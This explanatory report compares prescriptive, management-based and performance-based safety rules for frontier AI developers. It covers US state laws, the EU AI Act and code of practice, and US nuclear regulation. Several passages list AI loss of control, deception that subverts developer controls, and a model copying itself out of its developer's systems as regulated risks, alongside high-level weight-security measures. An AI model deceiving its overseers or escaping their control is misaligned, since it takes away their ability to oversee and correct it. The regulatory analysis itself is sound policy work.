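# Prescriptive safeguard mandates and performance-based safety targets in frontier AI rules

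## What is the difference between prescribing safeguards and setting safety targets?

A prescriptive requirement names a particular feature, action or procedure that a company must use. A performance-based requirement sets a measurable or calculable result and lets the company choose how to reach it. For example, a regulator could write a prescriptive rule that orders a power plant to install a scrubber. It could instead write a performance-based rule that caps the plant's sulphur emissions, and the operator could then burn cleaner coal, improve the plant's efficiency or install a scrubber. Lawmakers now face the same choice in regulating the companies that build the most capable AI models.

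### The models and the harms

RAND, a US research institute, defines a frontier model as one that is at least as capable as the best existing models when its developer builds it. That standard changes every few months, so lawmakers often use computing power as a stand-in for capability. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on frontier developers, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

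Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a model, such as a filter on its inputs and outputs, training that makes it refuse certain requests, access for vetted users only, or security controls around the weights. To find out which safeguards a model needs, developers run capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something dangerous, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Each developer also writes and publishes its own safety framework, a document that describes how it assesses and manages severe risks.

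Both kinds of rule address harms that are rare and very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has a similar list but adds the large-scale manipulation of what people believe and do.

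### Means or ends, one cause or the whole problem

A regulator can write rules that are neither prescriptive nor performance-based. The US pipeline safety agency asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, to compare the two types. The resulting report, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), concluded that people used both labels too loosely for the comparison to work, so it classified rules by two features instead.

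One way rules differ is in whether they require a means or an end. Requiring a certain valve or inspections at fixed intervals specifies a means, while requiring that everyone be able to leave a building within a set time specifies an end. Some rules do both, such as one requiring employers to supply protective equipment (a means) that has passed a fire test (an end).

The other feature is how much of the problem a rule covers. A micro-level rule targets one contributor to the harm, and a macro-level rule targets the harm as a whole. The report's second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, illustrates both with the US road safety regulator. To reduce deaths in crashes, the agency has issued hundreds of standards on lighting, braking, stability and so on, each aimed at one cause. To reduce fuel use, it sets an average that each carmaker's whole fleet must meet, without regulating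 engine size or weight.

Crossing the two features gives four designs:

| Design | What the rule commands | Common labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | An action aimed at one cause | Prescriptive, design standard, specification standard, technology-based | Build the pipeline from a specified grade of steel |
| Micro-ends | A result at one point on the path to harm | Performance-based, output-based, market-based | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level |
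| Macro-means | A process for finding and reducing the whole risk | Management-based, performance-based, system, goal-based, safety case, enforced self-regulation | Establish and carry out a safety management programme |
| Macro-ends | Avoidance of the harm itself | General duty, liability, outcome-based | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

The macro-ends row contains different kinds of rule. A general duty is a broad obligation to avoid a harm, and regulators enforce it mostly after something has gone wrong. The fuel economy rule also targets the whole problem and requires an end, but it sets a number that the agency can check every year. A legal cap on the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe would belong in the same row as a general duty, but it would be a performance-based requirement in the ordinary sense, provided that someone could calculate the probability.

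Either kind of rule can be strict or lenient. A regulator that wants to cut a risk by 50 or 90 percent can prescribe technology that it expects to achieve the cut, or it can require the cut and let companies decide how to make it. The National Academies committee saw no reason to think either design inherently better at reaching a given level of safety. A developer who objects to a prescriptive requirement may therefore be objecting to its strictness, in which case switching to an equally strict performance-based requirement would not help.

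### One aim written as four rules

Preventing the theft of model weights is a good test case because the aim is simple and can be written into a rule of any design. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that an attacker who obtains the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it found that security varied across the industry and might not hold against sophisticated attackers. The four versions below treat theft as the whole problem, although it is only one route to a catastrophe. Their wording is illustrative and does not come from any statute.

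As a named control, the rule might require the developer to encrypt its stored weights and have two authorised employees approve every transfer. An inspector would check the encryption settings, the list of people who hold the keys and the transfer log, and could find a violation perhaps years before anyone tried to steal the weights. But a developer could pass the inspection and still have its weights stolen another way, such as from a compromised server that holds them decrypted while the model runs.

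Written as a test result, the requirement might be: *once a year, an independent team of ten experienced security professionals, with several months, a budget of EUR 1 million and no inside access, must try to copy the weights and fail.* The team's size and budget come from the EU code's glossary, where they describe the non-state outside attackers a developer should plan for. The regulator would examine the testers' report, their skill and independence, and whether the system they attacked was the one in daily use. It would learn of a breach when the testers succeeded in copying the weights. A weakness that appeared a week after the test could go undetected for a year, and because the test covers only outsiders, it would not show whether a disgruntled employee could steal the weights.

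The choice of attacker also determines how demanding the test is. RAND has a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a December 4, 2026 Financial Times report, citing two unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic sit at or just below level 3. Level 3 is enough to keep out cybercrime syndicates but not skilled hackers working for a government. A developer at that level might well pass the test above but fail one that uses a state-backed team.

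A rule requiring a risk process would read: *the developer must identify the ways in which someone could steal its weights, assess each one, choose and apply controls, and review the plan every six months.* The regulator would read the analysis and the plan, then look for evidence that staff had carried out the plan. A missing or overdue plan would be obvious at the first audit, but poor judgement in a complete plan is much harder to detect, because an inspector has to know a good deal about security to notice an attack route that the developer left out. Even a successful theft would not prove that the developer broke the rule, because the rule requires a process and the developer may have followed it.

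The general duty is the shortest: *the developer must prevent the unauthorised copying of its weights.* It gives an inspector nothing specific to check in advance. The regulator investigates only after somebody discovers a theft, which may take a long time because copying a file leaves the original in place. A penalty cannot then recover the copies. The threat of a penalty can still change behaviour beforehand, but the National Academies committee gave reasons to doubt that it will always be enough. Companies may underestimate their liability because they do not expect an incident, or because bankruptcy limits what they can lose.

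So a named control is the easiest design to check early but the furthest from what the public cares about, and a general duty is the reverse. Regulators rarely use only one design. The committee studied pipeline and offshore oil regulation in four countries, and regulators used all the designs in every case study, according to *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a later presentation by committee member Coglianese (2019). The EU's provisions on model theft already combine designs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a broad obligation in the AI Act to protect models from theft, for which the code of practice specifies access controls, encryption, protection against insiders and simulated attacks.

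### Why "performance-based" misleads

"Performance-based" appears twice in the table of designs because people use the term for both kinds of rule. The pipeline agency that commissioned the study used it for its integrity management rule, which requires operators to run a programme to find and fix weaknesses in their pipelines. The US offshore drilling regulator used it for a similar rule. Neither rule requires a company to keep failures below a set number. Many of the committee's members started work mistakenly believing that such rules were called performance-based because they demanded safety outcomes, and some of the people who briefed them believed the same.

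The committee offered two explanations for why management-based requirements are often called "performance-based". First, they let companies design their own programmes, and flexibility is also the best-known trait of rules that set required results. Second, "performance" is an attractive word. US politicians have demanded measurable results from public programmes for decades, so a proposal with that label probably has a better chance of success.

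In substance, a management-based requirement is closer to a prescriptive one than to a performance-based one, because the regulator prescribes how the company must manage itself. The company may choose its own valves and inspection dates, but it must carry out the risk analysis and write the plan.

The word "prescriptive" has a milder version of the same problem. Some of the committee's informants applied it to any rule that left companies little room, including emission limits that only one technology could meet. They used the word too loosely, but they had a point about the effect. Coglianese notes that when only one method can achieve a required result, the rule is no more flexible than an order to use that method.

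For AI, the practical danger is that a law could be credited as performance-based without setting any level of safety that developers must reach. For example, a law might require developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A legislator could easily call that law performance-based because it gives developers plenty of freedom, but developers could comply in full whether their thresholds were lax or strict.

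### Two other choices that people mix in

The design of a rule is separate from the kind of analysis behind it. A deterministic analysis starts from a fixed list of accidents and tests whether the protections would cope with each one, with some margin to spare. A probabilistic analysis covers a much wider range of accidents, estimates how often each would happen and weights the consequences accordingly. *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), a white paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the agency's older rules as largely deterministic in analysis and prescriptive in form. That history probably explains why people treat "prescriptive" as a synonym for "deterministic", and "performance-based" as a synonym for "probabilistic".

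Both prescriptive and performance-based rules can be written with or without probabilities. The white paper states that a performance-based approach "can be implemented without the use of risk insights", meaning the findings of risk assessments. The yearly break-in test, for example, sets a required result but is based on one assumed attacker and uses no probabilities. A cap of one in a thousand on the yearly chance of theft would set a result on probabilistic grounds. A regulator could also base a prescriptive rule on a probabilistic analysis, by estimating the likelihood of every known attack route, finding that careless transfers account for most of the total, and requiring two-person approval in response.

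A rule's legal force is also separate from its design. The National Academies committee reserved the word "regulation" for binding commands, but voluntary documents come in the same four designs. In US offshore drilling, the same management-based design went from voluntary to binding. The regulator began encouraging operators to follow an industry guide to safety management programmes in the mid-1990s. It proposed a mandatory version in 2006 and completed the rule in October 2010, about six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers.

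The EU's AI Act imposes a binding but broadly worded duty on model security. The voluntary code of practice goes into far more detail, and developers who decline to sign it can show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the code's own objectives, which are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

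## Which kinds of requirement do frontier AI laws contain now?

The frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now consist mainly of management-based requirements, together with prescriptive rules about publishing documents and reporting incidents. None of the four sets a measurable level of safety that a model has to reach. New York's legislature came closest in 2025, when it passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but it replaced that text before the law took effect.

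California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and signed an amendment rewriting it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect in stages during 2027 and 2028.

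Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause widespread harm to health, safety or society. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives providers a detailed way to meet those duties.

| Provision | Where it appears | Design | Maximum penalty |
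|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 (from 2028) | Management-based | California: $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 | Prescriptive | As above |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 | Prescriptive | As above |
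| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 | Prescriptive | As above |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | RAISE, SB 315 | Prescriptive | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | SB 315 (from 2028) | Prescriptive | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Article 55 | Management-based | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
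| Ensure "adequate" cybersecurity | Article 55 | General duty | As for Article 55 above |
| Define acceptable risk, and proceed only if the model meets the definition | EU code | Management-based | None of its own |
| Use the listed security controls or equivalents | EU code | Prescriptive, with a performance-based alternative | None of its own |
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | EU code | Prescriptive | None of its own |

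The EU fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act. The voluntary code carries no fines, but a provider that signs it and then ignores it loses a ready way to show that it complies with Article 55.

### A framework whose contents the developer chooses

The core requirement of all three state laws is that large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A frontier developer counts as large if its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a model's capabilities as a possible catastrophic risk, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally.

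California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) judged the differences between the New York and California laws minor but meaningful, and the convergence more important. The laws are closer than some summaries suggest. New York's amended text defines catastrophic risk the same way California's law does. It does not contain the threshold of 100 casualties or the minimum of $100 million in computing costs that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) attributes to it.

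None of the three laws specifies where a developer must set its thresholds or which technical safeguards a model must have. One developer could add safeguards once its model can give a biology student real help with a weapon, while another could wait until its model can stand in for an expert adviser. Both would comply, because each would have defined a threshold and described what happens when a model crosses it. A framework must also describe how the developer approaches "incorporating" national and international standards and industry best practices, but the laws do not make any particular standard binding.

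An earlier version of SB 53 required a "safety and security protocol" describing the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The legislature replaced the protocol with the present framework, which requires less detail.

The duty to comply does give the framework some force. If a developer commits in its framework to having two employees approve every transfer of model weights, a transfer with one approval is a violation, and the state attorney general can sue for a penalty. The rule is prescriptive, but the developer wrote it and can change it without a regulator's approval, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Under that wording, a developer could drop the two-person check weeks before telling the public.

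### Publication, incident reports and audits

The states are much more specific about what developers must disclose. Whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet that last requirement by saying so. Developers may publish the report on the day of release, and no regulator has to review it first.

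Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California, a developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by giving written notice, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change.

The incident-reporting rules have firm deadlines but a narrow trigger. All three laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

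- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk;
- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury.

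Under these provisions, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it has led to injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not have to report the theft. By the time the duty to report arose, the thief might have had the weights for months.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a qualifying incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

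Smaller frontier developers, with revenue of $500 million or less, must also report incidents and publish the basic part of the transparency report. But the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company would not face them for missing a deadline.

Only Illinois requires an independent audit. California's legislature considered including an audit requirement in SB 53, starting in 2030, but removed it before the final vote. Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and publication requirements. The report must also explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The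 developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The audit tests compliance with the framework, not the framework's quality. Even this limited audit may be hard to staff. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves roughly a year and a half to develop one.

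### The EU makes release depend on the developer's own test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to evaluate its model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity. The duties to evaluate and mitigate are management-based. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, gives risk-management policies as an example of how providers should meet them.

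The cybersecurity duty concerns a result, but it works more like a general duty because "adequate" is not a measurable standard. The Commission does not have to wait for a theft before enforcing it. Its enforcement powers, which start on August 2, 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), include requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls.

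The code goes further than the state laws because it ties development and release to the outcome of a risk assessment. A signatory first identifies risks, which must include the four that the code specifies, among them cyber offence and loss of control. It analyses each risk and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It then compares the model with the risk tiers defined in its framework. For the four specified risks, the tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

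The signatory must also allow a safety margin for possibilities such as that its tests may miss some of the model's capabilities or that users may find ways around the safeguards. If it cannot determine that the risks are acceptable, it must not proceed until it has taken further measures and repeated the assessment.

This resembles a performance-based requirement because a model can fail, but the signatory decides what counts as failing. It can express its estimates in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers, and two signatories could reach different verdicts on identical models without either breaching the code. The code limits that freedom by requiring signatories to use evaluation and risk-modelling methods that are at least state of the art, and to give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable. The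 regulator would therefore be able to see an unusually lax tier, which the state laws do not guarantee. But the AI Office does not have to approve a model before release. Signatories normally supply their report by the time the model goes on the market, and the AI Office can accept an interim version, with the full report up to 15 business days later.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) leaves out key performance indicators for judging signatories and strengthens the reporting commitments instead. It says readers should not expect such indicators in the final version.

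One provision in the final code depends on measured results. A signatory can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a reference model on every relevant benchmark, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no materially different risk scenario and no known difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The reference can be a model that has passed the code's full assessment, or one that was already on the market when the code came out in July 2025, if there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If a model qualifies for each risk, the signatory is exempt from some duties, including outside evaluations and six-monthly report updates.

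The benchmarks in that provision measure capability, on the reasoning that a less capable model can do less harm. They do not set a minimum level of safety. The exemption will seldom apply to the most advanced models, which usually outscore their predecessors.

Some parts of the code's evaluation process are prescriptive. Reports to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories must engage qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe or an early search fails to find any. After a failed search, a signatory can proceed without them but must count the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

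### A security goal with no pass mark

To guard against model theft, the code requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects based on its models' current and expected capabilities. A developer that expects government hackers to target its models should therefore include them, but the code leaves that forecast to the developer. The goal does not have to state how likely the protections are to hold, or for how long.

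An appendix then lists objectives and pairs each with specific measures. To prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage or in transit, signatories should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. To reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of their systems, they should run it in an isolated environment. They should also check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could get access to the weights.

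The code prescribes these measures by default but accepts performance-based alternatives to all of them. A signatory whose organisation or infrastructure makes a listed measure unsuitable can use another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitution in its report to the AI Office.

Substitutes for the listed measures are hard to police because the objectives set no minimum standard. One objective is to reduce the risk of social engineering, in which an attacker tricks staff into giving access. Reductions of 5 percent and 95 percent would both fit that wording. The AI Office will probably have to ask whether a substitute works about as well as the listed measure, in this case filtering suspicious email, so the prescriptive list would set the standard.

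Signatories do not have to apply these requirements to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

The code also sets deadlines for Article 55's duty to report "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when they learn of the model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The five-day rule expressly covers the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is injured. A signatory would therefore have to report the intelligence service's theft described above to the AI Office, even though it would not have to report it to California. Signatories must also send follow-up reports at least every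 four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

### The release ban that New York dropped

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a standard for the model itself. It barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A first violation could cost up to $10 million and later ones up to $30 million.

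This requirement was about ends and covered the whole problem, since a developer could not satisfy it merely by publishing a framework or installing a filter. It was not performance-based in the ordinary sense, because the bill set no level at which a risk became unreasonable. It most resembled a general duty, except that a developer could violate it by releasing a dangerous model even if no disaster followed. The Future of Privacy Forum's label for the provision, "strict liability", fits poorly because strict liability normally applies however reasonably a company behaved, while this ban depended on a judgement about reasonableness.

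The ban had a predecessor in California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. To judge reasonable care, a court would look at what the developer did, such as whether it ran sensible tests, hired competent people and responded to warnings, whereas under a ban on unreasonable risk it would look at the model the developer released. A developer that took every sensible precaution but still ended up with a very dangerous model might satisfy a duty of care and yet be unable to release the model under New York's ban.

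SB 1047 combined its duty of care with demanding prescriptive rules. Before training a model, developers would have had to put in place cybersecurity protections, a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The bill also required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and it capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. SB 53 omitted all of these provisions, although the audits and the 72-hour deadline have since reappeared in other states.

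New York dropped its ban during negotiations between the governor and the legislature. The amendment replaced the whole article containing the ban with one modelled on SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that several important provisions of the original remained, including the 72-hour deadline. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million.

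Two traces of the old standard remain in the final RAISE Act, and neither limits risk. The opening findings include the statement that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. SB 53 has a nearly identical passage. In both laws the passage declares the legislature's intent and carries no penalty. The final RAISE Act also still stops some developers from releasing models, but the condition is now administrative. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

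A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will run the law and can write rules to implement it. The Act specifically allows the office to consider additional reporting and publication requirements, but does not mention a power to set a maximum level of risk.

Some general duties remain even though the ban was dropped. All three state laws preserve obligations under other laws, so someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim where state law allows one. They could not sue under the frontier AI laws, because only the attorney general can enforce those in court.

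### Federal opposition and federal substitutes

The US federal government has actively opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI because it worries that overregulation will slow development, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed SB 315 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such laws. CSIS still sees an emerging consensus around requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

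California and New York laws already allow developers to follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's, if the responsible state office designates one. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Even guidance that is voluntary at the federal level could qualify, and a developer that opted into it would violate state law by departing from it. The developer would still have to meet the state's requirements for a framework and transparency reports, because the federal standard would replace only the incident-reporting rules.

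Illinois lets a federal measure replace more of its law than California and New York do, but sets a stricter condition. The federal measure must also require independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois law. A federal rule that covered only incident reports could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

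## What does the US nuclear regulator mean by "risk-informed" and "performance-based"?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Since the 1990s it has tried to write rules that, unlike frontier AI laws, set a measurable level of safety. The commissioners defined "risk-informed" and "performance-based" in the white paper introduced earlier, which their secretary sent to the agency's staff in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999).

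Nuclear regulators often combine the two terms as "risk-informed, performance-based". "Risk-informed" describes the evidence a regulator uses to decide what to require, and "performance-based" describes the form of the requirement.

### Three questions about risk

The white paper breaks risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. At a reactor, for example, a storm might cut off grid power and the emergency generators might then fail to start. The likelihood is a frequency with an uncertainty range, and the consequences might be a range of radiation doses to people nearby.

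Likelihood is usually the hardest to establish. Accidental overexposures to radiation happen often enough to provide some data, but serious damage to a reactor's core is so rare that analysts have to predict its frequency from other evidence, such as how often pumps fail and operators make mistakes.

The NRC's older, deterministic rules explicitly addressed only what can go wrong and what the consequences would be. Regulators considered likelihood when they chose the fixed list of accidents, called design basis events, but did not quantify it. The agency first estimated reactor accident probabilities systematically in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which helped establish probabilistic risk assessment, the formal method for the probabilistic analysis described earlier. In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using the method more widely, as far as techniques and data allowed.

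### Why the commission rejected "risk-based" decisions

A risk-based decision rests solely on the numerical result of a risk assessment. The commission declined to endorse such decisions because the assessments were too uncertain. Its example was completeness, which is uncertain because analysts can include only the accident sequences they have thought of.

Suppose a regulator allows core damage no more than ten times in 100,000 years of operation. Analysts find three accident sequences that would cause it four times, three times and once in that period, for a total of eight, so the plant passes. If they have overlooked a fourth sequence that would cause it three times, the true total is 11 and the plant should have failed, but they could not detect the omission from the arithmetic.

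A risk-informed decision weighs the same estimate alongside engineering judgement, safety margins and defence in depth. Defence in depth means using several successive protections so that safety does not depend on any one of them. A regulator might insist on a strong containment building even if the estimated chance of core damage were very low, because the building could also hold back radiation from an accident nobody had predicted.

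Risk estimates can justify relaxing rules as well as tightening them. They may show that an old requirement guards against something that hardly matters, or that the rules don't adequately cover a common route to an accident. The white paper also accepts probabilistic calculations to show compliance with certain criteria, such as dose limits, but the commission rejected basing a decision on the calculated number alone.

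Companies cannot easily predict the outcome when the regulator relies on judgement. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, notes that standards can vary from one application to the next when agency staff decide case by case. The Congressional Budget Office blamed changing requirements for much of the delay to reactors in the 1970s. A fixed numerical limit would be more predictable, but a company could meet it by leaving an accident sequence out of its analysis.

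### The four attributes of a performance-based approach

Under the white paper's definitions, a prescriptive requirement can specify "programmatic elements", so an order to run a risk-management programme would count as prescriptive. A performance-based requirement can set outcomes that a company can calculate but not measure, as well as measurable ones.

The commission expected a performance-based regulatory approach to have four attributes. *Guidance for Performance-Based Regulation* (Kadambi, 2002), a manual for NRC staff, gives the example of the diesel generators that supply a plant when it loses all other power. A prescriptive rule would dictate the maintenance work, the tests and the exact intervals between inspections, while a performance-based rule could simply require 95 percent reliability. The right-hand column below applies each attribute to the performance-based rule.

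| Attribute | Diesel generator example |
|---|---|
| Measurable or calculable parameters exist for monitoring performance | The share of test starts that succeed |
| Objective criteria exist for judging performance | At least 95 percent |
| The company is free to choose its means, in ways that encourage and reward better results | The operator sets its own maintenance and testing schedule |
| Missing a criterion is not in itself an immediate safety concern | A generator that scores 93 percent in tests will still probably start, and the grid normally supplies the plant in the meantime |

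A performance-based approach also changes inspections. An inspector would focus on whether a pump works rather than whether the technician who serviced it had the right training. If the pump failed, the inspector would examine the company's methods to find the cause.

The NRC has since broadened what can count as a measurement. Its *Background and Staff Guidance on Performance-Based Regulation* adds "objectively observable" parameters to the measurable and calculable ones. Kadambi's example is housekeeping, which affects fire risk but has no natural unit. An inspector could rate it using defined categories, such as high, medium and low. Such ratings let the agency write performance-based rules for more activities, but inspectors are more likely to disagree about a housekeeping rating than about how many times a generator started.

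According to the white paper, regulators may be unable to set objective criteria for some applications, in which case a performance-based approach "would not be feasible". This limitation matters for AI models because their most dangerous abilities are hard to measure.

### A missed target has to leave time to act

Kadambi calls the last attribute in the table "pre-eminent". A performance-based rule lets a company try its own methods, and some of those methods will fail. The regulator can tolerate a failure only if it learns of it before anyone gets hurt.

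The NRC's public explanation of its approach uses skydiving as an example. A law might require every parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it. At a typical free-fall speed of 120 miles an hour, a skydiver whose parachute has not opened at that height has about 28 seconds before hitting the ground, which is enough time to use a reserve. A rule that required only a safe landing would be closer to the outcome everyone cares about, but no one would detect a violation until a skydiver had died.

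Kadambi divides the safety margin into a physical part and a temporal part. The physical margin of a pressure vessel is the difference between the pressure it can hold and the highest pressure engineers expect in an accident. The temporal margin of a pool of spent fuel could be the time between detecting that the water has warmed and its boiling. Either margin has to be much larger than the uncertainty and normal variation in performance. If engineers might be wrong by 20 units of pressure, a margin of 10 units provides little assurance of safety.

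The NRC's indicator for unplanned reactor shutdowns includes a wide margin. A plant with up to three shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation gets the best rating, green. Four to six shutdowns put it in the white band, and seven to 25 in the yellow band. The NRC treats performance as unacceptable only in the red band, above 25. A fourth shutdown therefore has only a minor effect on safety, but it changes the plant's rating. Because shutdowns also cost the operator money, it has a strong reason to find the cause long before the plant approaches the red band.

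The need for a margin conflicts with the aim of setting targets at as high a level as possible. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the commission, favoured high-level targets because they leave companies more freedom. They can also be better measures of safety. A generator may perform badly even if every part meets strict quality standards, and one made from ordinary commercial parts may work well, so it makes sense to test the whole generator. But each step up, from part to generator to reactor to public health, brings the measurement closer to the harm and leaves less time to correct a failure. Kadambi offers no formula for this trade-off and expects staff to work it out by trial and revision.

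### Each property can exist without the other

The skydiving example also shows that a rule can have one of these properties without the other. A law that required each company to assess its risks and reduce the biggest contributors to accidents would be risk-informed, but not performance-based, because it would set no required result. One company might comply by fitting automatic opening devices and another by improving its training. In the terms used for AI rules, that law would be management-based. The 5,000-foot rule is performance-based because it sets a result, but it would not be risk-informed if a legislator chose the height without estimating any probabilities.

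The NRC relied on this distinction when it first published guidelines on performance-based rules in January 2000, noting that activities that could not be made risk-informed could still become more performance-based. Kadambi nevertheless recommends combining the two where possible, because risk estimates show which systems matter most and so where a performance target would do the most good.

### From health goals to core damage frequency

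A regulator that wants to set a target for the whole reactor first has to decide how safe is safe enough. The commission did this in a 1986 policy statement, which set two qualitative safety goals, according to the NRC's history of the policy, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life or health of any individual. The second is that their risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

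Two numerical objectives support the goals. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these limits to annual risks of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000.

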